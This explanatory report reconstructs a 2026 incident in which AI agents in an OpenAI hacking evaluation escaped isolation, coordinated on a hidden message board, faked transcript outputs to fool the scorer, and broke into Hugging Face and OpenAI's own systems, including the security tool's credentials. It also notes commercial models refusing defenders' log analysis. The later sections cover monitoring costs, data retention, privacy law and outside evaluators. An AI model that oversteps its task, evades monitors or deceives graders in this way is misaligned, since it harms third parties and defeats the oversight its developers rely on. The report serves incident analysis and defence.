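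METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with Redwood Research, reports that about 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 took part in the attack. Roughly 95 per cent of the attacking agents ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. Within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to produce the answers. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because they believed it would check whether they had obtained the answers honestly, which OpenAI's version did not do.

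### What each company could see

Most of the dates in this table come from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), which uses UTC.

| Date | Event | Record | Who saw it at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 April | An agent writes a file of its own to the package server | Server records | OpenAI names no one |
| 12 May | An agent leaves a note asking others for a missing file | The note and the agent's reasoning | OpenAI names no one |
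| 26 May | Agents use the server to reach the internet | Server records and transcripts | An internal team, at about this time |
| 27 June | Agents scan the internal network | Security alert | On-call responders |
| 4–5 July | The server fails, and responders find an unauthorised account on it | Security alert and server files | Incident responders and their leaders |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Transcripts at OpenAI, security telemetry at Hugging Face | Hugging Face's staff |
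| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in | Public statement | OpenAI, which contacts Hugging Face the next day |
| 19 July | Agents attack OpenAI's own systems | Security alert | Incident responders |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored | The files and Hugging Face's findings | Both companies |

The starting date is the least certain. The main text of OpenAI's report begins on 8 May, but its list of key events includes the file from 20 April. Willison (2026) compiled the dates in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* from a talk OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August. He puts OpenAI's response to the server failure on 4 July and its first contact with Hugging Face on 16 July, each a day earlier than in OpenAI's report. The report came later and gives many times to the minute, so its dates are probably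 more accurate.

### Warnings before the break-in

In late May, more than six weeks before the break-in, the internal team saw an agent using the message board, along with cases of forbidden internet access. OpenAI doesn't identify the team or say whom it told. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* stresses that OpenAI knew in May that models were reaching the open internet. Someone at the company knew, but the leaders who handled the July server failure apparently had not heard what the team saw.

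On 27 June a security tool reported scanning of the research network. The responders traced the scanning to ExploitGym and found that agents were using the package server as a message board and to move through the network. On-call staff then advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists this among several warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

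OpenAI gives no reason for the decision. Because the agents were taking a hacking test, staff may have mistaken the attack for assigned work. But METR found that the instructions limited each agent to one specified flaw in its target program, so attacking the package server was outside the task. The responders also seem to have missed how much access the agents had gained. Agents had obtained administrator rights on the server the day before and created accounts there, yet the earliest date OpenAI gives for responders finding an unauthorised account is 5 July.

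The response on 5 July was much stronger. Heavy agent activity had brought the server down late the previous day. Responders took it offline, preserved its storage, cancelled the agents' credentials and blocked the flaw they had found. OpenAI reported the flaw to the server's maker, JFrog, on 6 July and resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July. Agents regained internet access at 00:06 on 8 July, less than 47 hours after the rebuilt server came online, and had a new message board that afternoon.

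OpenAI had repaired the server but had not dealt with the agents' behaviour. According to the company, the leaders responsible for the response did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered that agents were communicating. On-call staff had identified the board eight days earlier. If the file on the July incident had included the June findings, the leaders would have had a reason to keep the evaluation off, because a new server would not stop agents from looking for another way to communicate.

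### Two investigations of the same break-in

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the company uses a language model to sort its security telemetry, and that correlating several signals exposed the intrusion. In a later technical timeline, Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 of the attacker's actions, the last at 14:14 on 13 July, and estimated that the agents had spent about two and a half days inside its systems.

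Most of that time fell on a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that serious alerts reach a responder within minutes on any day, which suggests that weekend alerts had been slower. OpenAI's three security alerts, on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July, also fell on weekends, though OpenAI doesn't mention staffing as a factor.

Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but their safeguards blocked requests that contained real attack commands. It then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run on its own machines, and finished the analysis in hours, when it would usually have taken days. The company recommends that defenders choose and test such a model before they need it.

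By 16 July Hugging Face knew much about what the attacker had done, but not who it was. It described an autonomous agent system, apparently built on software for security research, and said it didn't know which model was involved. OpenAI had the missing evidence in its transcripts, including one agent's reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized", after which the agent continued. But OpenAI did not yet know that the transcripts concerned the same incident. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data.

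An alert about a different attack finally led OpenAI to the answer. At 12:03 on 19 July, its security tool flagged unusual use of accounts connected to the package server. Agents were attacking OpenAI's own systems, though the company says this activity did not contribute to the Hugging Face break-in. Two hours and 40 minutes after the alert, the agents began reading stored secrets. They eventually read 956, including credentials for the security tool's own sensors. Responders began stopping the evaluation at 17:37, more than five and a half hours after the alert.

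The next day, responders found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had stored outside OpenAI, and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after its own break-in. Its investigators had also found the name of OpenAI's package server and the same outside storage account. These three matches left little doubt that the two incidents were connected, and finding them required records from both companies.

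In its first public account on 21 July, OpenAI said that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally. This was accurate but incomplete. The alert came six days after Hugging Face had cut off the attackers, yet readers could easily have taken the statement to mean that OpenAI's monitoring had caught the break-in.

### Where the warnings failed

A warning can fail because nobody recorded the event, nobody reviewed the record, a reviewer did not escalate it, or the people who received it did not link it to other evidence. All four happened in OpenAI's case, but missing records were the smallest problem.

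METR estimates that its data covered a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the main message board between 7 and 13 July. Most transcripts lacked small portions, often because the agent's computing environment had reset. In at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, an agent had also disguised some of its actions, so the transcript showed a false command or result. The cases METR found were small tests meant to fool the automatic scorer, and METR saw no sign that the agents were trying to deceive people.

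OpenAI's account of the disguised actions is more reassuring, saying that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors ultimately see. METR says that agents altered outputs in the transcripts it received, which it believed were the real ones. Both statements could be true if OpenAI's monitors read a separate log, but neither report says whether they do. The answer matters for any system that relies on transcripts to catch misbehaviour.

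**Recorded but not reviewed.** This failure affected the most material. Agents wrote openly about the message board from May, but OpenAI had aimed its chain-of-thought monitoring mainly at staff use of coding agents, not at research runs. The server's contents would also have looked strange to anyone who opened them. By 20 July, the area with the main message board held about 20 million files and directories, of which about 1.2 million belonged to messages or shared files. METR's first impression was that fewer than 5 per cent of the rest came from legitimate use.

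The late May observation was probably reviewed but not escalated, although OpenAI doesn't say whether the team reported it to anyone. The June alert is a clearer case, because responders reviewed it, described the problem correctly and let the evaluation continue.

The incident reached the people responsible for security on 5 July, but they treated it as a compromised server. The same failure to link related evidence occurred on a larger scale between 16 and 20 July, when two companies investigated the same agents without knowing that they were the same.

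### Delays in other cases

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Axios reports that Meta has also said its models hacked real systems during pre-release testing. Another case, involving Australia's Medicare portal, dates from 18 June, and one involving Google dates from May.

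The table measures delays from the event itself. A range means only the month is known, and a blank means the date is unknown.

| Case | Event | First signal | Recognition | Disclosure | Event to recognition | Event to disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message board at OpenAI | 12 May | About 26 May | By 20 July | 5 August | Up to 69 days | 85 days |
| Hugging Face break-in, as seen by OpenAI | 11 July | 19 July | 20 July | 21 July | 9 days | 10 days |
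| Hugging Face break-in, as seen by Hugging Face | 11 July | | By 13 July | 16 July | About 2 days | 5 days |
| Anthropic's evaluations | April | | | 30 July | | 91–120 days |
| Medicare portal | 18 June | | August | 10 September, to the government | 44–74 days | 84 days |
| Google | May | | | September | | 93–152 days |

Hugging Face, the victim, was the quickest to recognise what was happening. A company under attack may notice stolen credentials or strange programs on its own servers. The company whose agent is responsible may see only an evaluation still running, so it has to look for harm elsewhere.

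The last three rows don't show which of the four failures occurred. Anthropic's staff presumably believed the evaluations were properly isolated, so they may have had logs but no reason to check them. Someone may also have noticed in April, and the company may have spent the following months investigating. The Medicare and Google dates are also ambiguous, since a long delay before disclosure can come from slow detection, slow investigation or a decision to wait.

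### How clear the signals were at the time

This reconstruction works backwards from the break-in, with the benefit of hindsight. An investigator who knows the outcome can pick out the few relevant records from millions of others. OpenAI's staff had to judge each alert without that knowledge, in a research environment where tools often broke and some agents had been told to attack software. OpenAI doesn't report how many similar alerts its staff closed that spring, so outsiders can't tell how unusual the June alert looked.

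The objection is strong for the earliest records. An unexpected file on a package server in April could have been a bug. The 12 May note was a request for a missing data file, which even a careful reader might have seen as a harmless oddity.

It is much weaker for 26 May and 27 June, because those signals showed that a boundary had already failed. OpenAI had forbidden internet access, and an internal team saw agents using it. A month later, responders knew that agents meant to be isolated were communicating and moving through the network. Staff could have concluded that the isolation wasn't working without foreseeing an attack on Hugging Face. Pausing one evaluation to find out why would have been a small disruption compared with what followed.

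On 16 July, OpenAI had enough evidence to justify searching recent transcripts for attacks on Hugging Face. Hugging Face's description of autonomous agents with security-research software resembled OpenAI's own evaluations, and OpenAI had found agents' credentials and unauthorised accounts on its server only 11 days earlier. The description alone was not enough to identify OpenAI, because many other organisations also run security agents. OpenAI later found relevant transcripts for METR partly by searching for Hugging Face's web address and other signs of the intrusion, though by then investigators knew which other signs to use.

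OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". It also claims that its present monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This claim is weakened by hindsight, because OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to make the monitors in its retrospective review better at finding this behaviour. Even if the claim is right, "more than a day" probably means an alert around 9 or 10 July. Staff had already received an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, so another would have helped only if they had responded to it differently.

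### What the companies changed

OpenAI's plan covers all four failures, and parts of it were still in development when the company published it in August.

| Failure | Announced change |
|---|---|
| Nothing recorded | More sensors on the machines that run agents, and a common minimum of account and network monitoring |
| Recorded but not reviewed | Automated monitoring of reasoning and actions in frontier training runs and evaluations |
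| Reviewed but not escalated | Severity levels that determine which behaviour staff must escalate, with round-the-clock paging for the worst |
| Escalated but not linked | A single response process that names the security, safety and research teams to involve |

The escalation rules matter most for the June alert. OpenAI's list of behaviour that may require escalation includes attempts to get round a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents. The plan also sets out who can pause a run, isolate systems or approve a restart. Under these rules, on-call staff who found a message board would have had less discretion to let the evaluation continue, provided the severity levels, which OpenAI has not published, are strict enough.

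Other changes would shorten the time between deciding to stop an evaluation and stopping it. OpenAI is building tools that can stop every run of a given evaluation at once, and wants to end evaluations automatically if the people it pages don't respond quickly. It is also adding decoys that trigger an alert when an agent touches them. Agents in a cyber evaluation have no legitimate reason to use a decoy, so staff can't easily mistake that activity for assigned work.

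OpenAI responded quickly when a model in training reached the internet in September, which suggests some improvement, but this was a single case, and the whole company was watching for this behaviour at the time. The incident also shows that a model in training could still get past its isolation, even though detection was faster.

Hugging Face closed the routes the agents had used to run code, tightened controls on its clusters and sped up its paging. None of these changes would let it identify whose agents were attacking. The two companies worked that out by comparing stolen credentials, and neither company's published plan includes a standing way to exchange such evidence. OpenAI's new protocol does cover notifying affected parties once OpenAI has identified them.

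### What the published accounts leave out

In *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Forlini (2026) calls OpenAI's monitoring inadequate and notes that the company learned of the break-in a week after it happened. She also notes that OpenAI's report omits the exact prompt, code excerpts and the agents' messages that staff had shown at Black Hat. Hugging Face's technical account is shorter but includes code and evidence from its systems. OpenAI's blog post, however, does quote some messages and reasoning.

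IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) points to gaps in governance as well as monitoring. IANS advisers say OpenAI's report leaves open which standards and controls the industry should adopt. The report's failure to explain particular decisions is a more serious omission for judging the delays. OpenAI reports what on-call staff advised on 27 June, but not what they knew about the May observation or whom they consulted. It also doesn't explain why no alert came until the day after the server failed.

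METR could not fill these gaps. OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts were from 7 July or later. The agreed scope excluded the effectiveness of safeguards, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned fixes. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from METR's report, though METR says the redactions not flagged in the report were unimportant to its conclusions.

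METR's three investigators had six days on site and far more text than they could read, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to analyse most of it. They found that the model made errors and often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reviewing, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. They checked what they could by hand, and their broad account agrees with OpenAI's and Hugging Face's. Finer details, such as why particular agents joined the attack, are less certain.

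According to The Decoder, METR wants a fuller investigation after incidents like this, to trace the behaviour to particular training runs and test whether the developer's fixes address the cause. METR acknowledges that this could take weeks or months. These steps mostly concern the models, so investigators would also need the responders' messages, the incident tickets and interviews with the people on call to explain the 23 days between the June alert and the discovery on 20 July.

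## False alarms, privacy and restricted access

In any search for rare events, false alarms can far outnumber true ones. Suppose an operator handles 10 million interactions a day, 10 of them harmful, and its detector has a true positive rate of 99 per cent and a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent. Each day it raises

10 × 0.99 ≈ 10 true alarms

9,999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 10,000 false alarms

Only about one alarm in 1,000 is true. If a reviewer needs three minutes for each alarm, reading them all takes 500 hours a day, or full-time work for more than 60 people. Raising the true positive rate to 100 per cent would add one true alarm every ten days and would not reduce the workload. For half of the alarms to be true, the false positive rate would have to fall to about one in a million.

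The same detector would suit the bank much better. With 2,000 conversations a day and perhaps one harmful conversation a month, it would raise about 60 false alarms a month, which one employee could read in three hours. But the bank would struggle to tell whether the detector works, because it would see only about 12 harmful conversations in a year. A detector that catches only 90 per cent of harmful conversations on average would still have a better than one in four chance of catching all 12.

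### What a second stage saves and costs

Large operators usually pass alarms to a slower, more accurate detector before a person reads them. Suppose this second detector flags 95 per cent of the harmful cases it receives and 1 per cent of the harmless ones.

| | Harmful cases flagged per day | Harmless cases flagged per day | Review time per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 9.9 | 10,000 | 500 hours |
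| Both stages | 9.4 | 100 | 5.5 hours |

The operator misses one more harmful case every two days and saves nearly all of the reviewers' time. But the 1 per cent figure is optimistic if it comes from ordinary conversations, because the harmless cases that reach the second stage are those that already looked harmful, such as a toxicologist's questions about poisons. If the second stage wrongly flags 20 per cent of those, reviewers still get 2,000 false alarms a day.

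Two detectors that work in different ways are less likely to share mistakes. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) combined an activation probe with a separate language model trained as a classifier. The errors of the probe and the classifier overlapped less than those of two separate classifiers, and the combination let fewer attacks through than either did alone.

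In the resulting system, the probe checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to the classifier. Anthropic tested it on a month of real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, starting on 1 December 2025. The probe escalated about 5.5 per cent, and the system flagged 0.05 per cent for refusal. At 10 million interactions a day, that would be 550,000 escalations and 5,000 refusals. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on a chip for running language models, describes the 0.05 per cent as harmless queries. Most of them probably were, because the classifiers detect requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and few people ask for that. But the figure covers every refusal, and Cunningham and colleagues don't report how many were correct. Automatic refusal also means that false alarms block users' legitimate requests instead of taking up the operator's reviewers' time.

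The compute savings follow from simple arithmetic. In an earlier version, the first stage was a language model that cost a third as much to run as the second, and about 10 per cent of traffic went on to the second. If checking all traffic with the second stage costs 1, the two stages together cost

1/3 + 0.10 × 1 ≈ 0.43

The first stage accounts for 77 per cent of this. A probe takes almost no compute to run, so the total falls to about 0.055 × 1, roughly an eighth of the earlier total. This table compares the versions, and the last column shows how many serious weaknesses hired testers found.

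| System | Compute, relative to the first row | Share of traffic refused | Weaknesses per million test queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.073% | 19 |
| One classifier that reads the whole exchange | 150% | 0.038% | 9 |
| Two stages, both language models | 28% | 0.036% | 9 |
| Two stages, with a probe first | 3.5% | 0.050% | 5 |

The final version uses by far the least compute, but it refuses about 1,400 more interactions in every 10 million than the version before it. Its advantage in the last column is uncertain because it is based on a single weakness found in about 198,000 attempts.

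*Constitutional Classifiers* reports that Anthropic's original classifiers added 23.7 per cent to computing costs and raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points. The refusal figure came from 5,000 conversations, so it represents only about 19 extra refusals. *Exstill* cites a more recent Anthropic estimate of roughly 1 per cent of compute for traffic to Claude Opus 4.

Monitoring AI agents for every kind of misbehaviour costs more than screening for a few dangerous subjects. In August, OpenAI put the cost of its own monitoring at about 20 per cent. *Exstill* reports that OpenAI has since extended misalignment monitoring to all tool use by outside customers of GPT-6 Astra, and that the company acknowledges a significant compute cost.

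Much of the saving comes from not sending most traffic to the better detector, so it can't catch what the first stage misses. OpenAI's internal monitoring partly compensates by passing on a random 5 per cent of the activity that its probes don't flag. With 10 million interactions, as in the example, this would mean about 500,000 extra checks a day. If the first stage missed one harmful case a day, the sample would include one about every 20 days. Over several months, that is enough to reveal that the first stage has a blind spot, but it doesn't stop the harm.

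### Why providers want to keep conversations

A reviewer can judge an alarm only if the conversation has been kept. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days for companies that call its models through an *API*, the interface that programs use to send requests. The logs can include prompts, answers and classifier results. Approved customers can instead choose *zero data retention*, which keeps their content out of these logs.

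OpenAI still stores some customer data under zero retention. It keeps images that its scanner flags as possible child sexual abuse material, and some features need storage to work. Files and fine-tuning jobs, for example, stay on OpenAI's servers until the customer deletes them. Data sent to an outside tool as part of a prompt is covered by that tool's own retention policy. OpenAI can also withdraw zero retention from a specific customer for specific models, with written notice, to investigate or prevent severe risks.

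Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has required 30 days' retention of conversations with its most capable models, including for business customers who previously had zero retention. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks become visible only across many requests, such as hundreds of slightly different attempts to get a refused answer, or a long espionage campaign. By default, no employee can read the conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open flagged ones, and the system records each access in a log they can't alter.

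OpenAI agrees about the risk. In Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), OpenAI's head of product policy gives the example of someone who asks about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access in another. An administrator doing routine work could ask either question, but the two together might suggest an attack.

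The delays in the 2026 incidents suggest that a 30-day retention limit may be too short. OpenAI took up to 69 days to recognise the significance of its agents' message board, and the agent's activity involving Australia's Medicare portal went unrecognised for at least 44 days. Those records came from the companies' own systems, not from customers' conversations, but a 30-day limit would have deleted the earliest of them before anyone knew they mattered. Longer retention also lets an operator run a new detector on old conversations, so staff who learn in June what a campaign looks like can check whether it began in March.

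### Why customers want providers to delete them

Intruders can steal stored prompts, employees can misuse them and courts can demand them. People paste passwords, medical histories and unreleased financial accounts into chatbots, so a log kept for security can become one of a company's most sensitive databases. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were looking for stored credentials, and old prompts are a likely source of them.

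Removing sensitive text from a log helps protect privacy, but it doesn't make the log safe to share. OpenAI has released a model called Privacy Filter that marks eight kinds of text, including names, addresses, account numbers and secrets such as passwords and API keys. International Business Times' *Inside Project Lily*, which summarises a 404 Media investigation, reports that OpenAI also uses a filter of that name before contractors read ChatGPT conversations and rate possible answers. Their work is meant to improve the model, not detect misuse, but it relies on the same kind of redaction. OpenAI told 404 Media that the filter can miss unusual identifying details and matters of personal significance, particularly in short conversations. A person who mentions a rare illness and a small home town may be identifiable even if they give no name or number.

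Data protection law also favours deletion. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation allows organisations to keep personal data in identifiable form only for as long as their purpose requires. Security is a legitimate purpose, but a possible future need is a weak justification for keeping every customer's messages for years. Many banks, hospitals and law firms have also promised their clients that no additional supplier will hold their data.

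Different records can be kept for different lengths of time. The bank might delete the text of ordinary conversations after 30 days, keep flagged ones until an investigation ends, and keep timings, token counts, tool names and weight hashes for a year. It could still find out which version of the model had answered a customer in March and how many accounts the agent had opened, though not what the customer wrote. The keyed hashes of account numbers would also need protection, since the bank holds the key and can link them back to people.

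### Monitoring that hides the text from the provider

Both companies have developed ways to look for patterns in conversations without storing readable copies themselves. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes Private Safety Processing, in which automated systems compare related interactions. The customer stores these interactions, or OpenAI stores them under encryption keys that only the customer holds. If the systems detect a risk, the customer gets the full alert and OpenAI gets only its category and severity.

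Anthropic's counterpart to OpenAI's system is Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Anthropic says in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* that customers can keep the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts and have their own staff review the flags. Anthropic doesn't charge for the system, but customers pay their cloud providers for storage and data transfer. OpenAI began introducing its system in September, and Anthropic's was in beta by late November, according to iXBT's *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026).

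Until its system is ready for everyone, Anthropic lets eligible customers use some covered models with zero retention for internal business applications. Anthropic's *Covered Models* says real-time classifiers still apply to this traffic. But for these customers, Anthropic has temporarily given up much of the stored evidence it called essential in August.

Under either system, the customer takes over the investigation. In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia points out that software can't detect behaviour over time without remembering something, and that zero retention moves the burden of keeping evidence rather than removing it. This mostly helps the bank, because its staff know which accounts an employee should be using and can recognise a stolen login. It works poorly if the customer is misusing the model, since a criminal won't report their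 own alerts. OpenAI would still receive a category and a severity, which might justify suspending the account, but an appeal would be hard to check.

A provider that receives only labels also can't compare prompts across customers. Anthropic identified large-scale copying of Claude partly because thousands of accounts sent similar prompts. With labels alone, it could have counted alerts but would not have noticed the repeated wording.

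A privacy-preserving summary, such as those Clio produces, gives more detail than a label but less than the full text. A summary of the bank's earlier trace might read "customer asks about a late payment; agent looks up account details and replies". An operator could use it to count payment questions, but it omits the second account that the agent opened, which was the only sign of a possible leak. The table compares what an operator can learn from each kind of record.

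| Record kept | What an operator can still find | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Full text | Patterns that nobody was looking for at the time | Nothing from the conversation itself |
| Summary | Common subjects and sudden growth in one of them | Exact wording, rare cases and details that seemed unimportant |
| Alert category and severity | Which customers trigger many alerts, and of what kind | Whether an alert was right |
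| Times and token counts | Bursts of automated activity and large-scale copying | What anyone asked for |

Companies are also trying to hide the text while the model processes it. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* describes services that run the model inside a trusted execution environment. Apple's Private Cloud Compute and Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp both do this. OpenAI has a similar system, Private Inference, in a closed test that Sam Altman announced on 25 November. The provider can put a safety classifier inside the protected environment, where it reads the text and sends out only a label. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk about OpenAI's work in this field, Tetali calls it "an open area of exploration".

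*On-device inference* hides even more from the provider, because the model runs on the user's phone or laptop and requests need not leave the device. The provider then has no central log that could leak, but it also cannot detect misuse unless the device reports it.

### Who can see what

The table shows what each party can usually see at each stage. Contracts and technical choices can widen or narrow most of the entries.

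| Stage | Developer | Cloud host | Deploying company | Outside auditor | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data ingestion | Sources, filters, hashes and the data itself | Accounts, storage use and connections | Whatever the developer publishes | Samples and records that the developer agrees to show | Public summary; EU authorities can ask for more |
| Training | Metrics, transcripts, checkpoints and job logs | Machine use and network traffic | Almost nothing | Selected checkpoints and records | Documents on request, where the law allows |
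| Evaluation | All results and transcripts | Machine use and network traffic | Published results and its own tests | Selected results and its own tests | Reports; the European Commission can run its own tests |
| Use through an API | Requests and answers, unless the contract or encryption prevents it | Connections, and any conversations stored with it | Its own prompts, answers and tool calls | Usually no customer data | Logs on request, for some systems |
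| Open weights on the deployer's servers | Almost nothing after the download | Machine use and connections, if the servers are rented | Weights, prompts, answers and tool calls | Whatever the deploying company shows | Whatever it can demand from the deploying company |

How much the host can see depends partly on how the customer buys the model. If a company uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google's agent platform, the retained conversations stay with that host, according to Anthropic. If it uses Anthropic's own platform on Amazon's cloud, Anthropic handles them. A host may also hold data that its staff can't read because the customer controls the encryption keys.

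If the bank replaced its downloaded model with one it called through an API, each response would contain an answer, a token count and a model name. The provider wouldn't send the weights or their hash, so the bank couldn't scan for backdoors, compare activations or prove that the same model had answered on Monday and on Friday. The model's lineage record would start with a name the provider chose. The bank wouldn't have the training data either, and any bill of materials the provider offered would probably be incomplete.

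The bank could still send the same few hundred test prompts every night and look for a change in the answers. This would probably reveal a major update, but a backdoor would stay hidden unless one of the prompts contained its trigger. The bank could also ask for a contract that requires the provider to give notice before changing the model, though it would have to trust the provider to comply.

An open-weight model runs without contacting its publisher, so once someone has downloaded it, the publisher has no account to suspend and no requests to screen. Users can share copies, remove any safety software that came with the model, or fine-tune it until its hash and behaviour no longer match the original. If the publisher discovers a fault, it can announce a correction but can't make anyone install it. This independence also helps defenders. When commercial models refused to analyse the attack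 on Hugging Face's servers, the company could use an open-weight model instead, without sending the evidence to another company.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act would give regulators more logs to read, but its logging rules don't apply yet. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The rules cover uses such as deciding who gets a job or a loan, so they would apply to a model that scored loan applicants but probably not to the bank's support agent. Article 19 requires companies that supply high-risk systems to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, including data protection law, provides otherwise. Article 26 places a similar duty on companies that use the systems.

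Six months is longer than the 30 days that OpenAI and Anthropic generally keep prompts, but the two periods don't necessarily conflict, because the Act requires a record of relevant events and doesn't generally require the full text of every conversation. A bank could meet the duty by recording times, versions, decisions and the names of the staff who reviewed them, provided these were enough to identify risks and monitor the system.

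Lawmakers postponed these duties shortly before they were due to apply on 2 August 2026. The amending regulation came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. Stand-alone high-risk systems now have until 2 December 2027, and those built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as lifts, have until 2 August 2028. After the provisional deal in May, Dumbris (2026) noted in *The EU AI Act Article 12 Deadline Just Moved* that the delay covered the logging duty but not the Act's rules for general-purpose models. This is also true of the final text, since the delay applies to Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, and the rules for general-purpose models are in Chapter V.

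Since August 2025, those rules have required developers to publish a summary of their training content, although developers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027. This also applies to open-weight models, so the bank could look for a summary from the publisher of its base model. Developers use the Commission's template to list the main datasets and the web domains that supplied the most text. The bank might learn that the developer had collected pages from another bank's website, but it wouldn't learn whether any of those pages gave the wrong deadline for disputing a payment.

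Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has also had power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model through an API or by other technical means, including access to source code, and fine the developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) says the July amendments also widened the enforcement role of the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. These powers are more useful to an investigation than the public summary because the Commission can ask for records that a developer would never publish, provided the developer kept them.

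Illinois has gone further on audits than any other US state. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit requirement begins on 1 January 2028. From then on, a frontier developer with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year must hire an independent firm to audit its compliance every year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* finds no equivalent in the California or New York laws.

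Only the state's attorney general can enforce the Illinois law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Even the higher maximum is only 0.6 per cent of the revenue threshold for the audit requirement, so reputation may be a stronger incentive than the fine. A compliance audit is narrower than an incident investigation. An auditor could confirm that a developer had a procedure for escalating alerts without reading the alerts its staff had closed.

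### Evaluators inside the laboratories

Anthropic and OpenAI have promised outside researchers closer access than any of these laws now requires. In September 2026, both pledged to bring in *embedded evaluators*, who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. The two companies have since agreed to different arrangements.

Anthropic has given six METR employees office space, company hardware and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't access customer data, legally privileged material or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and company practices, but it can require narrow redactions. METR may publicly dispute these redactions without revealing the removed material.

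Excluding customer data is understandable, since customers never agreed to let METR read their conversations. But without that data, METR can't sample alerts from real use and count how many were false, or look for harmful conversations that the classifiers missed. It can still examine how Anthropic measures the rates of false alarms and missed conversations, and monitor internal agents whose transcripts contain no customer data.

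METR has the highest of three levels of access that Anthropic is developing. Evaluators at the lowest level carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is at this level and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

OpenAI's agreements of 16 November are with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months and will publish two reports, according to thezvi. OpenAI may ask for confidential evidence to be removed, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish anything it learns only from talking to staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal. The blog welcomes the agreements but argues that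 they fall short of Altman's pledge of employee-level access. That criticism seems fair, since OpenAI says assessors receive only some of the resources its researchers use, depending on what each evaluation needs.

Commercial ties and a small team also limit the evaluators. Anthropic will pay directly for work by Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture, and the two companies already have a commercial partnership. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* cites an open letter in which evaluators argued that embedded assessors shouldn't have other significant business with the laboratory they assess. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people can't audit a frontier laboratory, because reading its internal reports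 would take most of their time. They could still investigate one question well, such as what happened to every security alert in a single month, if they choose the month themselves and the company has kept the alerts its staff dismissed.
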